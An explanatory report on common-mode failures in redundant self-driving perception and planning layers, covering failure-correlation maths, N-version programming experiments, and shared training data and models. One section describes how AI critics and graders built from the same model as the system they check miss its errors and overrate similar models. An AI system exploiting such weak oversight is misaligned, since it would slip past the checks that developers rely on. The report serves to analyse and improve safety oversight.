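# Common-mode failure in self-driving software: why redundant perception and planning layers may not be independent

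## What is a common-mode failure, and where does a self-driving car rely on redundancy?

In a common-mode failure, two or more redundant parts of a system fail in the same way at the same time, usually from one shared cause. Parts are redundant when more than one can do the same job. Aircraft designers triplicate some flight controls so that two working copies can outvote a broken one. The chance that all three break on the same flight is tiny, as long as each breaks for its own reasons. Makers of self-driving cars make a similar argument. A car with no human at the wheel may carry several kinds of sensor, a backup computer, software that checks the planned path and a second set of brakes, and a serious accident would seem to require several of these to fail together. How much safety this redundancy adds depends on whether the parts fail independently.

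*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard known as ISO 26262, defines a common-cause failure as one in which a single event or root cause, inside or outside the elements, directly makes two or more of them fail. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the elements fail in the same manner. One of the standard's examples is a pair of temperature sensors that check each other. If their readings differ by 5 °C or more, the system treats this as a fault and switches to a safe state. If both sensors drift together, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system does not detect the fault.

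ISO notes that how alike the two failures have to be depends on the context. When two processors run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs cycle by cycle, an error goes undetected only if both processors produce the same wrong result. Errors in a car's two perception systems can be much less alike and still be dangerous. One system may classify a pedestrian as a shadow while the other discards a few faint laser echoes as noise, so neither reports the pedestrian to the planner.

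According to the definition reproduced in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, failures are independent when the probability of their occurring together is the product of their separate probabilities. This means that the failure of one part does not change the probability that the other fails. Parts can lose this independence through a common cause or through a cascading failure, in which one part's failure causes the next to fail. Engineers try to achieve independence through diversity, making redundant parts differ in sensor, data, code or team so that they fail on different occasions. But building parts differently does not guarantee that they will fail independently.

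Independence between subsystems would make it easier for developers to show that a car drives better than a human. Direct statistical evidence takes hundreds of millions to billions of test kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test ...* that independent subsystems would greatly reduce the testing needed, and correlated ones would reduce it less.

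### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 50 km/h (nearly 14 metres a second) along an unlit street at night, and a pedestrian steps out from between two parked vans.

The sensors are the first part of the car to register the pedestrian. A camera records light that the scene emits or reflects. Its images have enough detail and colour for software to tell a person from a post, but they don't measure distance directly, so software has to estimate depth from geometry, as the review *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains. On a dark street the camera also receives little light, and oncoming headlights can swamp what there is.

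Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light, so a pulse returns from a pedestrian 60 metres away after about 0.4 microseconds. Millions of these measurements form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. Lidar supplies its own light, so it can work in the dark. Waymo (2021), the American robotaxi company, described its lidar detecting a pedestrian a city block away on a dark street on a moonless night. Fog, rain and surfaces that absorb the laser light weaken the echoes.

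Radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz, to measure an object's distance, direction and speed. Darkness does not affect it, and bad weather affects it fairly little. Its typical errors come from waves that bounce off walls or other vehicles, which can produce ghost objects where the road is clear.

The car's first opportunity for redundancy is in its sensors. Waymo (2026) relies on lidar and radar to maintain perception where a camera's view is limited. Tesla, by contrast, was pursuing cars that rely on video cameras alone, Fortune (2025) reported. Such cars have no second type of sensor to fall back on.

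Perception software then turns the sensor data into a world model, the car's internal picture of the road, the objects on it and their motion. Many designs do this by sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one world model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which a single neural-network component fuses camera, lidar and radar inputs over time. Redundancy at this step can be a second channel, a chain of sensors, computers and software that can do a driving task, or a defined part of it, on its own. A more modest form is to run several algorithms on several sensors in parallel. An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that with this approach "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian".

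*Near-field Perception for Low-Speed Vehicle Automation using Surround-view Fisheye Cameras* (2021) recommends running different types of vision algorithm side by side, but warns that they will probably use the same video feed, so a bad camera can make them all fail. If one algorithm starts from another's depth estimate, a designer cannot count the two as backups for each other.

Once the pedestrian is in the world model, prediction software estimates where they will go next. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a road test in which this step failed. The system detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly but failed to predict that the person would cross, and it did not slow down until the human driver took over. A second prediction algorithm with a different method might have helped, but a second sensor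 would not have, because the system had already detected the pedestrian.

The planner uses the world model and the predictions to choose a trajectory, which in this scene should involve hard braking. Before the car follows it, a checker may test the trajectory against safety rules and reject it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The value of a checker depends heavily on where its information comes from. In Waymo's 2025 description, the same decoder generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a design in which the safety layer takes in information from the main machine-learning layer. This design cannot rely on the usual assumption that the safety layer is free of faults,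 but it keeps its formal guarantees under a separate independence condition.

Finally, the car has to brake. Fu and colleagues place the brakes and steering outside the driving channel because several channels share them, so the brakes and steering need their own backups. Waymo lists a full secondary braking system, a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, and a second computer that brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the primary system has failed. Independent collision-avoidance systems can also slow or stop the car when the primary system does not respond. Each of these is a fallback, a component or manoeuvre that takes over when the main channel fails or a checker rejects its plan.

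Some developers merge much of this chain into one "end-to-end" neural network that turns raw images into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on such systems, a trend that Waymo's head of onboard software considers risky. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view. But such a network need not produce an explicit world model or prediction, and without one a second layer has less to compare with its own results.

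### Redundant and complementary sensors

Different types of sensor are redundant if each can do the job alone, and complementary if each supplies only part of what the job requires. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) argues that sensors are only complementary when their data is fused, because the system relies on all of them together to build its single world model. Mobileye, which supplies driving systems, was promoting a rival design with two separate channels. Waymo, which fuses its sensors, calls them both redundant and complementary.

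Both companies have a point, because the answer changes with the piece of information the car needs:

| What the car needs to know | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is something there? | Inferred from the image | Measured | Measured |
| How far away is it? | Estimated from geometry | Measured | Measured |
| How fast is it moving? | Inferred from successive images | Inferred from successive scans; measured by some types | Measured along the line of sight |
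| Is it a person? | Inferred from appearance | Inferred from shape | Little evidence beyond size and motion |
| What colour is the traffic light? | Yes | No | No |

The car has two direct measurements of distance and one estimate, but of the sensors on this list, only cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light. *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* (Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2020) calls this incomplete redundancy. The data from different sensors overlap only partially, each sensor contributes a subset of the information, and performance varies with the environment. The problem matters more in a driverless car than in one with driver assistance, because an assistance system with a failed sensor can switch itself off and leave the driving to the human.

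The overlap between sensors shrinks in the night scene, where the camera image is too dark to use. The car still has two measurements of the pedestrian's distance, but recognising a person now depends mostly on the shape in the lidar data. If there is also dense fog, the lidar echoes weaken too. Radar may still detect something moving into the road, but its data reveal little about what it is. So Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, would judge redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers, rather than by the number of sensors.

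Fusion software can adjust to such changes, for example by giving the camera more weight in clear weather and the radar more weight in rain, as Fu and colleagues describe. This makes good use of complementary sensors, but it also means that an error in the fusion step enters the planner's only world model, however many sensors the car has.

### Faults and functional insufficiencies

A failure can come from a fault or a functional insufficiency. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, such as a flipped bit in memory, a software deadlock or a cracked lens. ISO 26262 covers faults. A functional insufficiency is a limit of a system that works as built, such as a detector that misses an unusual object. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from these insufficiencies in systems free of the faults that ISO 26262 addresses. Glare,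 heavy rain or a pedestrian carrying a large sheet of cardboard might expose an insufficiency. ISO calls these triggering conditions. It considers functional insufficiencies especially relevant to machine learning.

Faults and insufficiencies are not always clearly distinct. ISO accepts that one could interpret an insufficiency as a systematic fault (a fault that developers build in), but treats it separately because the countermeasures differ. Possenti and colleagues also describe mixed cases, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, where a hardware fault and the weather combine to distort the image.

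A duplicate computer can protect against a random hardware failure, but not against a flaw in software that both computers run. Random hardware failures strike a particular component at an unpredictable moment. If a chip in the main computer burns out, the identical chip in the spare will most likely still work, unless both were exposed to a shared cause such as an overvoltage or a bad production batch. But if the hardware works and the main computer's neural network fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark, a spare running the same network on the same image will also miss the pedestrian. Adding a third copy and taking a majority vote would not help, because all three would make the same mistake.

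A different sensor or a differently built detector is more likely than a duplicate to catch what the first one misses, but it may also miss it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) allows credit for redundancy in safety testing only where the channels share no failure modes. Identical functional deficiencies, for example, would rule it out. A manufacturer can also keep the car away from some triggering conditions by narrowing its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive).

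Functional insufficiencies appear to be more common than system faults. Fu and colleagues examined more than 2,500 disengagements from California's reports for 2021, in which automated driving stopped during testing. They attributed five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults. The ratio is rough because the companies' reports varied in detail and were often ambiguous, and a disengagement is not a crash. Still, it suggests that plain duplication addresses the smaller part of the problem.

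### What the layers share

In this report, a layer is any part meant to catch another part's failure or take over from it, whether a second channel, a checker or a fallback. Layers can fail together because they share training, sensing conditions, a platform or the assumptions behind planning.

Shared training is the least visible of these from outside the car. Two networks trained on the same labeled examples may both miss the same unusual pedestrian. The overlap can extend to the tools that test the car. Waymo adapts one foundation model, a large general-purpose network, into the software that drives, the simulator that tests the driving and the "critic" that evaluates it. Waymo presents the shared model as a strength, and it does let improvements spread to all three, but a gap in the model could spread the same way.

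Sensing conditions can impair even physically different sensors at the same time. Fog, for example, scatters the light on which both camera and lidar depend. Low sun, however, may blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distance, and Possenti and colleagues find it fairly reasonable to treat the sensors as independent in such isolated cases.

The platform includes the computers, clocks, power supplies, calibration and maps that several layers use. A calibration error can make the system place objects in the wrong position while every sensor still appears to be working normally.

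Even when perception works, a shared assumption can make the planner and its checker fail together. If both use a motion model in which a person at the kerb stays there, the planner will propose driving on and the checker will approve.

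## How much does a second layer help when failures are correlated?

Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, each of which misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects someone. With one detector, a fleet that met 100 million pedestrians would miss 10,000 of them. With two detectors that failed independently, it would miss one. If the failures are correlated, the number is between one and 10,000, and even a weak correlation raises it a great deal.

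### The correlation formula

Suppose each layer fails with probability p on a given occasion. Let F₁ equal 1 if the first layer fails and 0 if it works, and define F₂ the same way for the second layer. Both have mean p and variance p(1 − p). Their product F₁F₂ equals 1 only when both layers fail, so its mean is the probability that both fail. The covariance of F₁ and F₂ is the mean of the product minus the product of the means, or P(both fail) − p².

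The failure correlation, written ρ, measures on a scale from −1 to 1 how strongly the failures coincide. It equals the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the answer for independent failures. The second is close to ρp when failures are rare, and it dominates as soon as ρ is larger than p. With p = 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

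| Failure correlation ρ | Probability that both layers fail | Share of the first layer's failures that the second layer removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 99.99% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | about 99% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 90% |
| 0.6 | about 6 in 100,000 | about 40% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

When failures are rare, the correlation ρ is roughly the probability that the second layer fails when the first one has failed, so adding the second layer cannot reduce failures by much more than a factor of 1/ρ, however reliable both layers are. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that a correlation of 0.01 limits the reduction to about a hundredfold, and that correlations this low are rare in nature. The small image-recognition networks they tested had correlations of about 0.57 to 0.74, so the 0.6 in the table is within that range.

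Correlation also reduces the benefit of making each layer more reliable. If both layers become ten times more reliable, joint failures become a hundred times rarer when the layers are independent, but only ten times rarer when ρ stays at 0.01. Correlation limits the benefit of a third layer too. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the effect when the third layer's failures have a correlation of 0.01 with the joint failures of the first two. With p = 1 in 10,000, all three layers fail together about once in 10 million occasions, compared with once in a trillion if they were independent.

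### The beta factor and majority voting

Reliability engineers often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into a fixed share β that come from a common cause and hit every layer at once, and a remainder that occur independently. For two layers this gives:

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1 and p = 1 in 10,000, the result is about 1 in 100,000, almost the same as for ρ = 0.1. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites values of β between 0.07 and 0.4 from an earlier study of redundant hardware. In that range, a second layer removes between 60% and 93% of failures.

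The model has a single parameter, β, the fraction of a layer's failures that have a common cause, but Littlewood doubts that β stays constant as a product improves. Suppose each layer fails 10 times in 100,000, and one of those failures has a common cause, so β is 0.1. The developers then fix nine-tenths of the individual failures but not the common one. Each layer now fails about 1.9 times in 100,000, roughly a fifth as often as before. But the two layers still fail together about once in 100,000, so β has risen to about 0.53. An engineer who kept using 0.1 would predict a joint failure rate about five times too low.

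So far, either layer could trigger the brakes alone. This catches the most pedestrians, but each layer's false alarms add to the total. If each detector reports a nonexistent obstacle once in 10,000 occasions, a car that brakes for either of two detectors will brake for nothing about twice in 10,000. Designers can limit this with two-out-of-three voting, in which the car acts on a report only when at least two of three layers agree. If false alarms are independent, the car then brakes for nothing about three times in 100 million.

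The vote misses a pedestrian when at least two of the three layers do. There are three ways for exactly two layers to fail, each with probability p²(1 − p), and one way for all three to fail, with probability p³. Under independence this gives:

P(vote fails) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

For p = 1 in 10,000, the voting arrangement fails about 3 times in 100 million, three times as often as two layers when either can brake. This difference hardly matters once failures can share a cause. With β = 0.1, both arrangements fail about once in 100,000, because nearly all the remaining failures are common to the layers and voting cannot correct them.

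Littlewood repeats an example in which a two-out-of-three system must fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If the components were independent, each could fail 18 times in 1,000. With a realistic allowance for common causes, each may fail only about 5 times in 1,000. The formulas above give the same limit of 5 when β is about 0.19.

Designers of automated-driving computers use the same kind of vote. In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer (2022) analyse a design in which three microcontrollers each process the sensor data and a fourth compares their outputs. They calculate its reliability by assuming that components fail independently. That assumption suits random hardware failures, but the vote gives no protection if the camera, radar and lidar that feed all three microcontrollers miss a pedestrian.

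Julitz, Tordeux and colleagues later simulated how long three-part systems last when the lifetimes of the parts are linked (*Reliability of Redundant M-Out-Of-N Architectures With Dependent Components*, 2024). Stronger links consistently shortened the life of systems that need only one working part. Results for two-out-of-three systems were mixed, and in one model the average lifetime rose with dependence while the most common lifetime fell. The average can rise because, once each part is more likely to fail than to work, a two-out-of-three vote among independent parts fails more often than a single part would. That seldom matters for well-maintained hardware, but it can matter for perception in a scene that most detectors get wrong.

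### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The formulas show how much correlated failures would reduce the benefit of a second layer, but not whether the failures of separately built layers are correlated. Software engineers argued about this in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without communicating. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Airbus already used two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two for signals around Gothenburg. The most optimistic reliability estimates for such systems assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

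In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs to one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases.

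Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 output values with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as a failure.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 inputs would have caused multiple failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

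The common faults appeared in programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. One of these faults was in the test for whether three radar points lay on a straight line. Several students measured the angle at one of the points and checked for 0° but forgot that 180° also makes a line. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that made the second fail.

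The results also show that a correlation coefficient can mislead when one layer is much weaker than the other. A program from Virginia failed on 71 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 1,368, including all of those 71. Their failure correlation is only about 0.23. In the formula for equally reliable layers, this would mean a second program removes more than three-quarters of the failures. But adding the Irvine program as a backup to the Virginia program would have removed none of the Virginia program's failures, while adding the Virginia program to the Irvine one would have removed about 95% of the Irvine program's. For unequal layers, it is safer to count how many of the better layer's failures the other one catches.

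Most pairs did far better than this one. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts of multiple failures, an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, while an average single program failed on about 700. So a second program removed about 98% of failures. If failures had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one input in a million.

Voting gave a similar result. The average three-program system failed on about 40 inputs in a million, roughly 18 times fewer than a single program, but the reduction would have been more than 600-fold if failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that the benefit varied widely, and that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer who builds only one system therefore can't count on the average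 benefit.

In an earlier experiment with professional programmers and commercial standards, a second version masked about 70% of the primary version's failures. That is a useful gain, but far smaller than multiplying two small failure probabilities would suggest.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment, arguing that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process. In their view, the student programmers had followed no required development method, the 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They said a properly managed process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted, and pointed to their own six-program study, in which identical faults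 were rare.

Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and the 200 cases only determined which programs could enter the experiment. The programs' failure rates were lower than any the UCLA group had published. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left its programmers less freedom to write diverse programs.

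Knight and Leveson's most important answer was that counting identical faults in the code, as the UCLA study did, can't establish independence. A voter compares only outputs, and Knight and Leveson found that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs. Its team, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, used a development method close to the UCLA group's and also rejected independence.

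Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the statistical question, because the critics had not tested for independence and the one comparable experiment agreed with theirs. The criticism of scale is stronger. The programs were written by students and were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson had written that the result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it was useless.

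For decades, the cost of writing the same software several times limited N-version programming to a few safety-critical industries. Language models have now made code much cheaper to write, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to experiment with producing many versions of a program from one specification. But lower cost does not by itself make the versions fail on different inputs.

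### Scenes that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proposed that independently written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others. A hard input is likely to make any program fail, whoever wrote it.

They described this with a function that later authors call the difficulty function, θ(x). For a driving system, let x be a scene. Then θ(x) is the probability that a layer, picked at random from all those that a given development process might produce, fails in that scene. If developers build two layers separately by this process, the failure of one in scene x says nothing more about the other, and both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall probability of joint failure is the average of this square over all the scenes the car meets. The mean of a square always equals the square of the mean plus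 the variance, so:

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Here p is the mean difficulty, which is also the average failure rate of a single layer. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every scene is equally difficult, so separately developed layers fail independently only in that case.

Suppose that 1% of scenes are hard, and that each layer fails in 1% of hard scenes and never in the others. If the layers fail independently within hard scenes, both fail in 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1 in a million scenes overall. Each layer alone fails in 1 in 10,000 scenes overall, so multiplying the two overall rates would give a joint rate of 1 in 100 million, which is 100 times too low.

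The two layers in this example share no parts, and neither affects the other. The first layer's failure shows that the scene is hard, which raises the second layer's probability of failure from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

The result matches the row for ρ = 0.01 in the first table because ρ is almost equal to the failure rate within a class of hard scenes when all failures fall in that class. The same failures could instead be concentrated in one scene in 6,000, where each layer fails 60% of the time. Each layer would still fail once in 10,000 scenes overall, but the two would fail together 6 times in 100,000, as in the row for ρ = 0.6. A test that reports only each layer's average failure rate would give the same result in both cases.

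Hard scenes also limit how much voting helps. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which programs failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 on average, and no input caused more than 10% of them to fail. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five orders of magnitude if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 programs, rather than the five needed under independence. They chose this distribution of difficulty for illustration, because nobody had measured one at the time.

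In a scene where more than half of all layers would fail, adding layers to a majority vote makes failure more likely. If each layer fails 60% of the time in a given scene, a two-out-of-three vote fails about 65% of the time. With two layers, either of which can brake, both fail in only 36% of such cases. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, with enough of these inputs, adding programs to a majority vote can first lower the overall failure rate and then raise it.

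The same reasoning applies to physical parts. Littlewood describes a model by Hughes (1987) in which the operating environment takes the place of the input. Two identical pumps may each have a 10% chance of failing to start. If that is because one environment in ten stops every pump of this type, the second pump adds nothing. If each pump has a 10% chance of failing in every environment, the pair fails 1% of the time. For a car, fog could be an environment that stops every sensor of one type.

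Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs of layers that a process could produce. Littlewood and colleagues explain that it can't give the reliability of a particular pair, which may be better or worse than average. Estimating the difficulty of a single scene would require testing many separately built layers on it, and a manufacturer normally has two or three.

The model also assumes that the two layers are developed separately, a condition that two detectors trained on the same labelled images do not meet. Their failures can be correlated even within a single scene, and the average of this extra covariance has to be added to the variance of θ. If that average is positive, the penalty is larger than the 100-fold figure in the example, which accounts only for variation in the difficulty of the road.

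### Layers with different weaknesses

The difficulty of a scene depends partly on the method. A dark street is hard for a camera and much less so for a lidar. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that developers build by deliberately different methods. Method A now has its own difficulty function θ_A, and method B has θ_B. The joint failure probability is the mean of their product:

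P(both fail) = p_A p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Eckhardt and Lee's formula is the special case in which the two functions are identical, so the covariance becomes a variance and cannot be negative. When the functions differ, the covariance is negative if the scenes that are hard for A tend to be easy for B.

If each method fails only in its own hard scenes, which make up 1% of all scenes, and has a 1% failure rate in those, the joint failure rate depends on how much the two sets of hard scenes overlap. If the sets are identical, the layers fail together in 1 in a million scenes, as before. If only a tenth of A's hard scenes are also hard for B, the rate falls to 1 in 10 million. If the overlap is no larger than chance, so that 1% of A's hard scenes are hard for B, the covariance is zero and the rate is 1 in 100 million. With no overlap, the covariance is negative and the layers never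 fail together.

Most of the benefit comes from reducing a positive covariance. Moving from complete overlap to chance overlap removes 99 of every 100 joint failures, and a negative covariance can remove at most the remaining one. A negative covariance would still help whoever has to prove the system safe, because multiplying the two failure rates would then overestimate the joint failure rate instead of underestimating it.

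Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation for the two universities' programs in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in a different experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues consider that case rather contrived.

Even with a positive covariance, different methods should do better on average than a single method if the layers they produce are equally reliable. Littlewood and Miller also proved that when one working layer is enough, designers should spread the layers as evenly as possible over the available methods. With five layers and three equally good methods, building two layers by A, two by B and one by C is better than building three of the five by A. This advice does not apply to majority voting, where Littlewood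 and colleagues note that a two-out-of-three system built by different methods can be worse than one built by a single method, even when the individual layers are equally reliable.

A designer who chooses a second layer for being different can easily overlook the condition of equal reliability. Suppose method A again fails in 1% of its hard scenes, which make up 1% of all scenes. Two separately built A layers then fail together once in a million scenes. Method B fails mostly in other scenes, but it is a weaker method and also fails in 5% of the scenes that are hard for A. An A layer and a B layer therefore fail together at least 5 times in a million scenes, so the more diverse pair fails at least five times as often.

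## How do shared training data, labels and models make layers fail together?

The difficulty model in the last section does not account for layers that learn from the same material. A neural network learns to detect pedestrians from a large set of labelled examples, not from a written definition. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights until its outputs match the labels, so what the network can detect depends on what the examples contain. If two detectors learn from examples with the same gap, both may miss the same pedestrian, even if they run on separate computers and use separate cameras.

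Waymo's technical descriptions from 2025 and 2026 show several places where layers can share training data, labels or models. They explain the system's design but give no failure correlations. The risks below are therefore inferences from the design, and Waymo has not reported them as failures.

### The same drives and the same labels

Suppose a fleet has driven millions of kilometres but has almost never encountered a recumbent tricycle, whose rider sits close to the ground with legs stretched forward. A camera detector and a lidar detector trained on data from these drives will both have very few examples to learn from. The two sensors register the tricycle differently, but neither detector has learned to recognise it. The lidar detector may still report an unidentified object, which is much safer than reporting nothing, but the planner may then predict that the object will stay where it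 is.

Developers try to fill such gaps by choosing what to train on. Waymo uses its critic, the software that evaluates driving, to flag poor driving in the fleet's records, then generates better alternatives and trains the driver on them. But an encounter the critic doesn't flag won't reach the training set by this route, and every layer that learns from the set will have the same gap. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which can reveal problems its software misses.

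Layers can also share labels. Labeling one image by hand takes between a couple of minutes and 90 minutes, depending on the detail, according to Gottschalk and colleagues. Developers therefore use large offline models to label recorded drives, and Waymo lists "advanced auto-labelers" among the steps that precede retraining.

A wrong label can do more harm than a missing example. If the labelling model misses a tricycle, the training set marks that part of the scene as empty road. Training then penalises a detector that correctly reports the tricycle, adjusting its weights to make the report less likely. Two detectors with different designs and sensors would both learn to ignore the tricycle. If the same model also labels the test set, the test will count their failure to report it as correct.

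Distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", has a similar effect. Waymo trains teacher models too big to run in a car and distils them into students small enough to do so. Learning from a teacher can make a student better, but two students of the same teacher are likely to share some of its mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured a related effect in language models. They trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The larger model improved less when its original mistakes were similar to those of the smaller one, whose labels could do little to correct them. Differences in accuracy between the two models explained part of this pattern, but a weaker relationship remained after Goel and colleagues accounted for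 them.

### One network behind several layers

Early self-driving systems used many specialised networks for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights. Waymo found this arrangement unmaintainable at scale and has moved to fewer, larger models, which make better use of large datasets. The change may well have reduced the number of failures, but more of the remaining ones can start in the same network.

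In Waymo's 2025 description, a Sensor Fusion Encoder combines the sensor data and produces a list of objects and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that summarise the scene. The Driving VLM, a vision-language model (a network that processes both images and text) that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual situations, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. Both components feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, draws maps, and generates trajectories and the signals for validating them. A slide in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), by Waymo's head of machine-learning platform, also shows one decoder producing both driving actions and predictions about other road users.

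If the encoders' outputs contain no information about a pedestrian, the decoder will predict, plan and validate as though the road were clear. Its outputs all depend on the same summary of the scene, so they aren't independent. The Driving VLM offers some protection, because it is a separate network and draws on Gemini's much broader training. However, Waymo says that vision-language models are too slow to control a car in real time and, used alone, aren't good enough at spatial reasoning. The Driving VLM could suggest a detour around a fire, but it probably wouldn't help much if someone stepped out from between two parked vans.

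Waymo also has a separate validation layer on the car, which it calls independent. This layer checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic law, and a limit on braking distance doesn't depend on training data. But the layer is itself AI-based, and Waymo's descriptions don't specify which data it was trained on or whether it has its own source of object positions. "Independent" could therefore mean anything from a separate program to a separate channel with its own training data and object positions.

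Perception and planning share the most in an end-to-end network, which does both together. Training uses the error in the final driving action to adjust every part of the network, so the early parts learn to pick out whatever improved the driving in the training examples. Training does little to make them represent an object that rarely affected the correct action, and if they leave it out, the later parts have no other source of information about it.

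Waymo also trains its model end to end, but it keeps explicit objects and road layouts inside the model, where other software can check them while the car drives. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that even the best models "with trillions of parameters still hallucinate", and that a car can't refresh and try again. This is a reason to want a second layer for any large driving model, including Waymo's.

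### Simulators and graders built from the driver's model

A simulator and a critic don't usually operate the car, but they affect which failures its developers find. If they have the same blind spots as the driving software, developers can miss a dangerous weakness.

Waymo's critic flags poor driving on the road and, after engineers have retrained the driver and tested the change in simulation, verifies the fix. During reinforcement learning, the driver improves by trial and error in a simulator, receiving rewards or penalties for its actions. Waymo argues that without a discerning critic the driver would risk "grading its own homework". But Waymo derives the driver and the critic from the same foundation model. If that model represents a recumbent tricycle as part of the road surface, the driver may pass too close to one and the critic may fail to flag the error.

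In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in language models that grade other models' answers. They used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the others, so the grader accepted any wrong answer that it had also given. As a result, graders systematically overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company.

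In a study of 9 graders and 39 graded models, Goel and colleagues also found that graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

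Unlike these graders, a driving critic can examine what happened after a decision, such as a collision or another driver's emergency stop. That evidence doesn't come from the shared model. Waymo also has human experts review its results. The language-model findings are most relevant to cases with no visible consequence, such as a near miss with someone neither the driver nor the critic detected.

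The simulator can only test the driver on scenes that it can generate. Waymo (2026) notes in its description of the Waymo World Model that most simulators in the industry learn only from the developer's own drives. They are therefore likely to lack the same rare objects as the driver's training data. Waymo built its own simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos. This simulator can generate situations that the fleet has never observed, and rare sights such as a tornado, an elephant or a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex.

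This weakens the link between gaps in the fleet's experience and gaps in the tests. But Genie 3 learned from 2D video, and Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data too. If the fleet has no lidar recordings of elephants, nobody has compared the simulator's predicted echoes from an elephant with real ones, so a lidar detector that passes this test may still miss a real elephant.

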